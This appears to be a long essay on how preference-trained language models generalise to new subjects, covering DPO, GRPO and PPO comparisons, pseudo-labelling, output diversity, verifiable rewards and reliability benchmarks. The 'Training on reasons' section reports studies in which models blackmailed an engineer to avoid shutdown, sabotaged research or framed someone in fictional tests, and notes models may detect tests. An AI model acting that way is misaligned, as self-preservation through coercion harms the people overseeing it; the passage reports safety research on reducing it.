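DPO, GRPO and PPO finish within 2 points of one another on news, but DPO does much better than the other two on Reddit. The news results therefore don't really support Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that DPO specialises too much in the training subject and that GRPO prevents this.

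All three methods raised the news win rate by 22 to 24 points over SFT, although every preference label concerned Reddit posts. This is strong evidence that preference training can carry over to a new kind of text. How much carried over depends on how the gain is measured. DPO raised the win rate by 30 points on Reddit (from 60% to 90%) and 22 points on news (from 36% to 58%), so the gain on news was nearly three-quarters as large. If the win rates are converted into score gaps with the Bradley–Terry formula, the gain on news is only half as large, because each point of win rate corresponds to a larger change in the score gap near 90% than near 50%.

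Oddly, PPO made Reddit summaries worse than they were after SFT. The team attributes this partly to PPO's known instability and to forgetting, and doesn't claim that PPO learned a more general skill. The methods may also have differed in how strongly they updated the model. The paper gives two learning rates for DPO, one of them ten times the rate for PPO and GRPO.

The other two methods also had large gaps on this task, 25.7 points for ORPO and 38.0 for KTO without any SFT.

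Most of Olmo's gap between Reddit and news arose in training, unlike Llama's. After SFT on both sources and DPO on Reddit preferences, Olmo's win rate was 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news, a gap of 21 points. The untuned model had been almost equally good at both, but tuning raised its win rate by 46 points on Reddit and 28 on news. Llama with DPO on Reddit data has a gap of 32 points, but 29 of them were there at the start. Olmo is therefore the clearer case of narrow training, even though Llama's final gap is larger.

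The example answers in SFT also mattered. Without any preference tuning, Llama's news win rate rose from 36.1% to 57.3% when SFT included news summaries as well as Reddit ones. That is nearly as much as DPO achieved with Reddit preferences. The order of training also made a difference, though the direction of the effect is hard to explain. The news win rate was 56.4% after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2% after the reverse order.

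### When the new subject scores higher

On the advice task, the gaps were small or negative. Untuned Llama won 54.6% of comparisons on engineering questions and 61.4% on cooking questions. After reward-based tuning on engineering preferences, it still did better on cooking, by 7 to 8 points with GRPO and 8 points with PPO.

After SFT and DPO on engineering data, Llama's win rate on cooking was 61.5%, almost the same as the untuned model's. This makes it doubtful that lessons about helpful engineering advice transferred well to cooking, even if the gap is small.

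The judge may also have been easy to please. One user asked whether the chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey do anything for the flavour. The DPO model with engineering training replied mostly about fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire, and even included a first-person anecdote about one. It is a logical answer, but not quite how a cook would talk about carrots. The team therefore repeated the evaluation with a judge prompt that penalised answers in the style of the wrong community:

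| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Standard judge | Judge told to consider the community |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering | 60.1% | 57.1% |
| SFT and DPO on engineering | 61.5% | 57.6% |
| SFT on cooking | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| SFT on cooking, DPO on engineering | 64.7% | 61.9% |
| SFT and DPO on a larger model's cooking answers | 75.5% | 79.0% |

Under the stricter judge, the models with engineering training lost 3 to 4 points, and the model that imitated real cooks lost 3.5. The team takes the engineering-trained models' losses as a sign that the standard judge had missed a mismatch in style. But the stricter judge wasn't penalising only engineers' habits, since the model that imitated cooks lost about as much.

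In the safety tests, starting scores again varied with the model, as did which subject was harder. The moderation tool passed 38.4% of untuned Llama's answers about cybercrime and 32.9% of those about violence, compared with 35.9% and 48.2% for Olmo. SFT on cybercrime brought little improvement on violence, where scores stayed around 40%. KTO applied directly to Olmo raised its scores to 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence, while DPO applied in the same way reached only 55.2% and 58.1%.

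A moderation tool checks whether an answer is harmful. On a new subject, harm may be easier to judge correctly than usefulness. An answer can pass the check without helping the person who asked.

### Borrowing labels from a larger model

Developers who want to improve a model's answers on a subject without labels can have a stronger model produce the labels, a method called pseudo-labelling. In Karouzos's version, a teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, wrote three answers to each prompt on the new subject. The team marked every one as better than the original human answer, without comparing the two case by case, and then trained the smaller model on these pairs. The size rule in Olmo 3's data works similarly.

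The results were the best in the study. On news, Llama's win rate reached 83.4%, and using a tenth of the synthetic data gave almost the same score. On cooking questions, win rates rose to 72–76%, compared with about 60% for methods without a teacher. In the safety tests, all the pseudo-labelled Llama models except the PPO one scored above 95% on violence.

The 83.4% came from SFT alone, which trained the model to imitate the teacher's answers. Adding DPO on the pseudo-labelled pairs lowered the score to 78.5%, and KTO and ORPO gave 83.0% and 82.4%, so the labels contributed little or nothing here. On the safety task, DPO lowered Olmo's score on violence from 95.6% after SFT to 63.1%.

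The gain could come from the teacher's skill or from practice on the right subject. To separate the two, the team had the teacher rewrite the Reddit summaries as well. These are Llama's win rates on news after SFT:

| Subject of the training examples | Human answers | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 36.1% | 44.2% |
| News | 54.9% | 83.4% |

The table gives no unique way to divide the benefit between the subject and the teacher's answers, because switching either one adds more when the other has already been switched. Starting from the top left, switching to the teacher's answers adds 8 points, and then switching to news adds 39, which fits Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the subject accounts for most of the benefit. In the other order, switching to news adds 19 points and then switching to the teacher's answers adds 28, so the teacher's answers account for more.

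### Does the judge share the teacher's tastes?

GPT-5 nano judged all the comparisons behind these win rates. In a check on 200 synthetic pairs, it chose the teacher's news summary over the human one 96.5% of the time. The teacher had instructions to write comprehensive, well-structured summaries. If GPT-5 nano favors those qualities more than readers of news summaries do, a student that copies the teacher will get a higher win rate than those readers would give it.

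In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that judges can favour students of related models. They trained students on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used the same three models as judges. Their leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is judging. Suppose a student of GPT-4o wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 50% when Llama judges. Its average win rate is 55%, and its win rate under its own teacher is about 9% higher than that average. The score averages this excess over the two students in a pair.

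| Pair of models, each both teacher and judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row is the closest to Karouzos's set-up, which had the same Llama teacher and a newer judge from OpenAI. It is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-4o and Llama didn't favour their own students over each other's. But the leakage score only compares the judges with one another, so it would still be close to zero if both favoured thorough, tidy answers more than people do.

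Human ratings could settle this, and the study has some for the advice task, where three volunteers rated 60 pairs of answers from each forum. They agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of the pairs that weren't ties, about as often as they agreed with one another. The volunteers weren't required to have expertise in engineering or cooking, so they might miss the same faults as the judge. The check also didn't cover news summaries, where pseudo-labelling had its largest effect. I trust the direction of that result more than the figure of 83.4%.

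### The cost in variety

Models trained on pseudo-labelled data wrote very similar summaries of the same news article. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and computed the average cosine distance between their embeddings. A score of 0 means the 16 summaries have practically the same meaning.

| Method | Trained on Reddit | Trained on the teacher's news summaries |
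|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The two methods that learn from the model's own new answers kept more variety than the rest with the teacher's data. But PPO, one of those two, had the least variety of all the methods with Reddit data, so learning from its own new answers doesn't always keep a model's answers varied.

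Summaries of different articles were also alike. Those of a piece on food trends and one on the Greek island of Kefalonia both opened with "The article discusses", followed by what the author describes or advises. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed this template, nearly the same rate as the teacher's, compared with about 0.2% of summaries by humans or by models trained on Reddit. Each summary reads well by itself, so a judge that looks at one at a time can't detect the repetition.

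Someone who wants one accurate summary loses little when a model's answers vary less, and may even prefer a predictable format. But when someone asks for ten story ideas, the other nine are less useful if they resemble the first. Variety also helps when a user retries after a bad answer, because a model that gives the same answer every time will repeat its mistake.

Training without pseudo-labels can also reduce variety. Kirk and colleagues had found that RLHF greatly reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt compared with SFT, and slightly reduced it across different prompts. Increasing the KL penalty, the obvious remedy, made the summaries worse and reduced variety further.

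Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through the training stages of three branches of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety in meaning:

| Branch | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
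| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, without SFT or DPO | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think branch lost most of its variety in SFT, where it imitated answers from just two teacher models. The Instruct branch learned from more sources and lost more of its variety in DPO. The team concludes that the training data matters as well as the method, although the branches also differ in other ways, such as Instruct's SFT starting from the Think model.

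Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the team counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on MBPP, a set of programming tasks, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about format. For stories, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of their variety, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

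Narrowing can also spread to subjects outside the training data. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tuned models towards one side of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, but left out questions about work and family. The models came to favour the trained side on those subjects too, and became less able to answer from the opposite side when prompted to. The effect appeared with SFT, RLHF and DPO. In most of the failures, the models also could not recognise which answer fitted the requested view, and training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability. The labels in this experiment were deliberately one-sided, so ordinary training should have a weaker effect.

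Developers can reward variety directly. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for word choices that lead to less familiar text. For Reddit summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of distinct word sequences was 40% higher than with ordinary RLHF, and the reward-model score was slightly higher. That score is a weak check on quality because it came from the reward model used in training. The variety of meaning barely changed, as the average similarity between summaries fell from 0.70 to 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the SFT model.

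### Training for a shift in advance

Pseudo-labelling requires knowing the new subject beforehand. Robust versions of DPO are meant to prepare a model for changes that the developers can't specify in advance. They minimise the loss under the worst conditions within a set limit, instead of the average loss on the training data.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, guard against three kinds of change. Some groups of questions may become more common, so the method gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. The prompts may change, so it shifts each prompt's embedding slightly in the direction that hurts the model most. The preferences may change too, so it assumes that a fraction ρ of the labels could be the other way round. With *m* for the DPO margin, the policy's implied score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, the loss for one pair becomes

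$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\max(m,0)$$

Ordinary DPO always gains by making *m* larger. Here, for ρ between 0 and ½, the loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}+\rho=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad m^{*}=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

With ρ at 0.05, the best margin is about 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the label. Pushing the two answers further apart than that raises the loss, which should keep the model from relying too heavily on any one comparison.

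The main test used preference pairs built from a dataset of short texts that express emotions. To create a prompt shift, the team replaced words in the prompts with synonyms. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, these were the pairwise accuracies:

| Method | Familiar data | Synonyms in the prompts | All three changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| WDPO, an earlier robust method | 84.9% | 85.1% | 84.2% |
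| TPO | 87.0% | 85.5% | 85.3% |

TPO recovers more than half of what DPO loses to the synonyms. But the losses were small, and a synonym is a much milder change than a move from Reddit to news. Accuracy on labelled pairs also doesn't show whether the model writes better answers. On general benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 79.6% on IFEval with the best of three TPO settings and 75.4% with DPO, but the two methods gave nearly the same results on tests of knowledge. Jian and Yang don't report win rates on a new subject, so their results can't be compared with the gains from pseudo-labelling.

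Researchers also disagree about which changes to protect against. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards only against errors and shifts in the preferences, on the grounds that developers control how they collect prompts and answers. That is reasonable for the training data, but developers don't control what people ask once the model is in use.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the weakness to DPO itself. DPO fits only the preference pairs it is given, so it can generalise poorly when those pairs cover a narrow range. RLHF also trains on the model's new answers and can use what the reward model has learned about them. The argument is plausible, and it fits the tests in which separately trained reward models usually handled new wording better. But in Karouzos's summarisation test, Llama's news summaries were about equally good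 after DPO, GRPO and PPO.

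## Unusual questions that models answer well

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Nobody had a correct proof before then, so no preference label could have marked one as better than a wrong proof. The result is evidence that models can answer well on questions far from their labelled prompts.

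Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further checks on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independent checker found no errors in the 1.48 million declarations the main theorems depend on.

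This refutes one version of the rule, in which a model needs labels on a question to answer it well. It is weaker evidence about neglected subjects, because although the Riemann hypothesis is extremely hard, people have written about it for more than 160 years, and developers train their models heavily on mathematics.

### What can stand in for preference labels

The proof had several sources of help that don't depend on preference labels. One was pretraining, since the proof builds on many published results and a model can learn such results from text. Another was Alpöge, who guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each source contributed.

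Training on verifiable rewards is a third reason models answer some unusual questions well. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The program might compare a number with an answer key, run software tests or check a proof with Lean. This requires nobody to compare two answers and no reward model, which could score an answer higher just for being longer. A flawed solution can still earn the reward if it reaches the right number by luck.

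DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested how far a model can get this way. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers trained a base model by reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference labels. The model received automatic rewards only for correct answers and for using the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, up from 15.6% before training.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, because working through a problem and going back over mistakes earned more reward. Since the verifiable rewards partly caused the longer reasoning, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the length. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score further, to 86.7%. But R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek trained the main R1 model with example answers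 and some preference-based rewards, which suggests that labels helped more with presentation than with correct mathematics.

Checking finished answers adds reliability without any training. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are sound. If a checker passes every sound attempt and 5% of the flawed ones, only 17% of the answers it accepts are sound. If it passes just one in 10,000 flawed attempts, 99% are sound. Even the first checker would rank a sound answer above a flawed one about 97.5% of the time, with ties broken at random. The reward models in the earlier tests ranked only about 64–75% of pairs correctly on unfamiliar data, so they couldn't check answers this way.

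Checking helps even more when it is applied to parts of an answer. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right one time in ten, its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If a checker confirms each step before the model moves on, the model needs about 1,000 attempts at individual steps, on average, to finish the proof. Real proofs don't fit this calculation as neatly, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

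### The coverage principle

No amount of checking helps if a sound answer never turns up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this precise for best-of-*N* sampling with a task-specific reward. They compare the pretrained model π̂ with a policy π_T that does the task well:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_T\,\|\,\hat\pi)=P_{x,\;y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

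This "coverage profile" is the share of the good policy's answers that are at least *N* times less likely to come from the pretrained model than from that policy. Best-of-*N*'s success rate falls short of the good policy's by this share, up to constant factors, so the method works well if and only if the share is low.

For example, suppose the pretrained model gives the correct answer to a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer is 9.5% in 100 attempts and over 99.99% in 10,000.

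For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, Chen and colleagues write only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They don't prove that the principle extends to all later training, which would mean that tuning can only bring out answers to which the pretrained model already gives enough probability.

GRPO's arithmetic shows why that is plausible. If one of eight answers to a prompt is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4, so training makes the correct answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. At least one answer is correct in 57% of groups of eight when the model is right 10% of the time, but in only 0.8% of groups when it is right 0.1% of the time.

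Training can still proceed in stages. Practice on easier problems may make a model more likely to produce the steps of a harder one, and it may then start to produce solutions it previously couldn't reach. Coverage at the end of pretraining therefore seriously constrains later training, but probably doesn't set a fixed limit.

The theory also explains why a model can predict text well in general and still fail on a rare kind of question. The coverage profile averages over prompts. If 1% of prompts are about salvage law and the model covers none of the good answers to them, the profile rises by only 0.01. In a graph-reasoning experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model's overall fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse.

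Their analysis assumes that the pretraining data includes good answers with reasonable probability. An unusual question is therefore much less of a problem if it is missing only from the labelled prompts than if it is also missing from the pretraining text.

### Transfer to new rules and new languages

The best-known controlled comparison of imitation with verifiable rewards is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In the first task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model had to follow a route through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training, but as "left" and "right" in the test.

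These are the scores under the changed rules, for the versions of the tasks that used only text:

| Task | Before the main training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

More training by imitation nearly destroyed the model's ability to navigate with the new directions, while reinforcement learning improved it. Reinforcement learning raised the card game score by only 3.5 points, to 15%, which is still poor. Performance under the changed rules improved by about 6 points when training allowed ten rounds of checking, compared with half a point when it allowed one. Imitation was still useful, because reinforcement learning failed when the model hadn't first learned the output format from examples.

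The earlier paper's title is too strong. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) retested the card game, along with a box-pushing puzzle, and traced much of SFT's failure to training prompts that always stated the same rules. A model can learn to answer such prompts correctly without using the stated rules. When the training prompts varied, SFT models followed new rules well, and training on example answers with worked reasoning helped them with harder versions of the tasks. Variety in the training data seems to matter at least as much as the choice between imitation and reinforcement.

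Preference training can also carry over between languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, made a small multilingual model less toxic by training it with DPO on English preference pairs alone. Across 17 languages, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. The transfer was stronger for languages whose sentences the model represented similarly to their English translations. This fits the coverage argument, because such shared representations come from pretraining.

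Avoiding insults is simple to learn and may transfer more easily than a sense of what makes an answer useful. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to usefulness. They trained reward models on preferences in one language and used them to tune models for summarisation and dialogue in another. In the best cases, people preferred the tuned model's answers to the untuned model's more than 70% of the time. Sometimes a reward model from a different language gave better results than one from the same language. Given these results, InstructGPT's French story about the frog was probably not a fluke.

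### Training on reasons

Good conduct is harder to check automatically than the answer to a sum. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to gaps in their safety training. Most of that training had used ordinary chats, without the software tools that the scenarios involved. It had worked well enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but it didn't carry over to a model acting on its own.

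The team then tried several sets of example answers on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
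| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The model in the second row was trained on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very like the test, and it barely improved. Adding the reasons for the behaviour to the examples made a much larger difference. The result for the last set is more surprising, because in those chats a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on this set worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

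How the answers were written mattered a great deal. A model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The team also tried selecting examples with the preference model from its RLHF training, but this worked even worse than the plain demonstrations. They suspect the preference model was itself a poor judge of these situations.

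Training on close copies of a test can hide a problem. After training on such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Another part of Anthropic's research may explain why reasons help. The same demonstrations can fit more than one principle, much as the same preference labels can fit more than one reward. The researchers therefore train the model on documents that discuss the principles before showing it any demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar with documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which together cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

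These results are good evidence that a model can apply a principle in a new setting. But although the advice chats had a different format from the tests, both involved someone who could reach a goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. Some of the improvement might also come from models getting better at recognising a test, which would make them look safer than they are in real use.

### Where no program can check the answer

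A model that does well in mathematics may answer open-ended questions less well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between the two. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that most evaluations of AI research measure tasks where success is easy to verify.

Computers confirmed the Riemann proof within a day or so, but explaining it to people is open-ended and takes longer. Rubinstein's guide, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

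Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

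The two agents proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. Their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats, but they didn't come up with better ideas.

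The study covered two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Human researchers produce thousands of conference papers a year, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why agents failed at this while Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the proof came months later, and an expert guided the work.

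More recent results are mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and adds that these are getting harder to measure. The update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

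Yet METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. So models are improving at judgement too, from a lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes uneven performance. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did less well on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to do and to verify.

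None of these studies varied the preference labels. They show a gap between checkable and open-ended work, but the gap could come from missing rewards, weak coverage or the length of the tasks. Better labels might not close it quickly. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. Training a reward model on judgements like those would introduce a lot of noise.

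### When missing labels matter little

Missing preference labels matter least when a model gives a sound answer at least occasionally and a reliable check can identify it. A request for a program in an obscure style can meet both conditions if the user has good tests. If the tests are poor, a wrong program may pass them.

Labels for a particular kind of question also matter less when a good answer meets the same standard as in the labeled questions. A summary in Portuguese should be accurate and clear for the same reasons as one in English, so a model that knows Portuguese well can use what it learned from English labels. This is more likely when the training prompts are varied and when the examples include explanations of why one answer is better than another.

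A question about Norwegian salvage law may meet none of these conditions. The pretraining text may contain little on the subject, and no program can check the advice. The model may have learned how careful legal advice sounds from labels on other legal questions, but it can't learn Norwegian salvage law from them.

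## How much reliability to expect on routine questions

Most requests to chatbots seem routine, and a model can fail on them even though people expect it to be reliable there. A question can seem routine because many people ask it, because most people could answer it, or because its wording resembles that of thousands of others. A question often has one of these properties without the others, and no single one guarantees a correct answer.

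### Common, easy and familiar-looking

A common question may still be hard to answer, even though developers probably have labelled prompts similar to it and plenty of pretraining text on its subject. Many people presumably ask whether their back pain will go away without treatment, and a good doctor couldn't answer from that one sentence.

Other questions are easy for people but rare as prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture with a question about how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Anyone who can see the picture can count the mugs, so few people would need to ask.

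A question can also have a common form but rare content. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author. The question is worded like one about Einstein's birthday, but far fewer texts give Kalai's.

| Question | Do many people ask it? | Can most people answer it? | Do many texts give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
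| What is the capital of France? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will my back pain go away without treatment? | Yes | No | Only in general terms |
| How many of these mugs have no steam? | No | Yes | No, it depends on the picture |
| When is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? | Only with other names | No | No |

Only the question about France has all three properties, and leading models should almost never get it wrong.

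### Right once or right every time

How reliable a model looks depends on how researchers count its attempts. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k$$

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them are. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of being right, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%. Pass@*k* suits tasks where a checker can pick out a correct attempt, such as computer-checked proofs. For someone who relies on every answer without checking it, pass^*k* is more suitable.

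Comparing pass@4 with pass^4 helps distinguish erratic errors from consistent ones. Suppose another model is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10%. Its average accuracy is also 90%, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90% because repeated attempts never change the outcome.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, applies the strict measure to easy questions. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. Kelly's team tested 18 models on it. The top five answered 96–98% of single attempts correctly, but their family scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

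A family counts as a success only if all 16 answers are right, four for each of the four prompts, as Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains. The models answered each prompt six times, so the team had to estimate the result for four attempts. The usual method takes the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right. If *c* of the six are right, that chance is

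$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

which is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. One slip in six therefore costs a prompt most of its credit.

A requirement of 16 right answers sounds as though it would ruin almost any model's score. If errors were independent, these would be the family scores:

| Accuracy on single attempts | Family score with independent errors |
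|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 97% | 61% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 92% |

The top five models did much better than their single-attempt accuracy would predict if errors were independent, so their errors must cluster in certain families. A family score of 85.8% means failing about 19 of the 136 families. If those families contained all the wrong answers, roughly 3% of the total, the models got about a fifth of the answers in them wrong, or three to four out of 16.

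GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model with the highest score, shows the same pattern more strongly. It was right on 97.8% of single attempts and had a family score of 92.4%, compared with the 70% expected if its errors were independent. In the families where it failed, it probably got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

Yet the top five models solved every family at least once, which Kelly and colleagues report as a family pass@4 of 100%. A user who gets a right answer to such a question may get a wrong one the next day.

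Clustering also matters for longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96–98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks because small error rates compound. If errors are independent and accuracy is 97%, the chance of a flawless run drops below half at 23 steps. When errors cluster, the kinds of steps in a task predict failure better than the number of steps. A short task with one step the model handles badly may fail more often than a long task made up of steps it handles well.

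Small differences between models on this test mean little because it has only 136 families. Sampling error alone is about 6 points in either direction for a score near 86%.

### Which easy questions go wrong

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam. According to Rojas, 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Another public prompt requires listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order.

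Images also appear in 316 of the exam's 544 prompts, but that doesn't fully account for the errors. If visual mistakes happen only on prompts with images, the models were wrong at least about twice as often on those prompts as on text prompts. If the top five models' errors split the same way, at most about 2% of their answers to text prompts were wrong.

Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text and symbols. A counting error that Kalai and colleagues describe suggests why. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in all ten attempts. A model receives text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, wrote the word out letter by letter and counted one D. Reasoning can recover the spelling because the model has learned how its tokens are spelled.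 It may have no similar way to recover a detail that it misread in a picture, and any further reasoning will then rest on that error.

A model's general strength doesn't determine how well it answers easy questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines several difficult tests (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Faisal reports that on Humanity's First Exam, the same model got everything right in only 73.7% of question families, behind at least five other models. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

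### Why these scores aren't everyday error rates

The exam deliberately collects questions that models sometimes get wrong. Kelly's team began with failures that people had shared on social media and used them to list the skills worth testing. They then wrote new seed prompts and tried each one four times on five models, among them Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of those 20 answers was wrong and reviewers agreed that a failure on it would look absurd.

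If each answer has probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that a question passes this filter is

$$1-(1-e)^{20}$$

A question with an error rate of 0.1% passes the filter only 2% of the time, while one with an error rate of 20% passes 99% of the time. If 95% of the easy questions in a pool have the low error rate and 5% have the high one, the average error rate is 1.1% across the pool but 14.5% among the questions that pass the filter.

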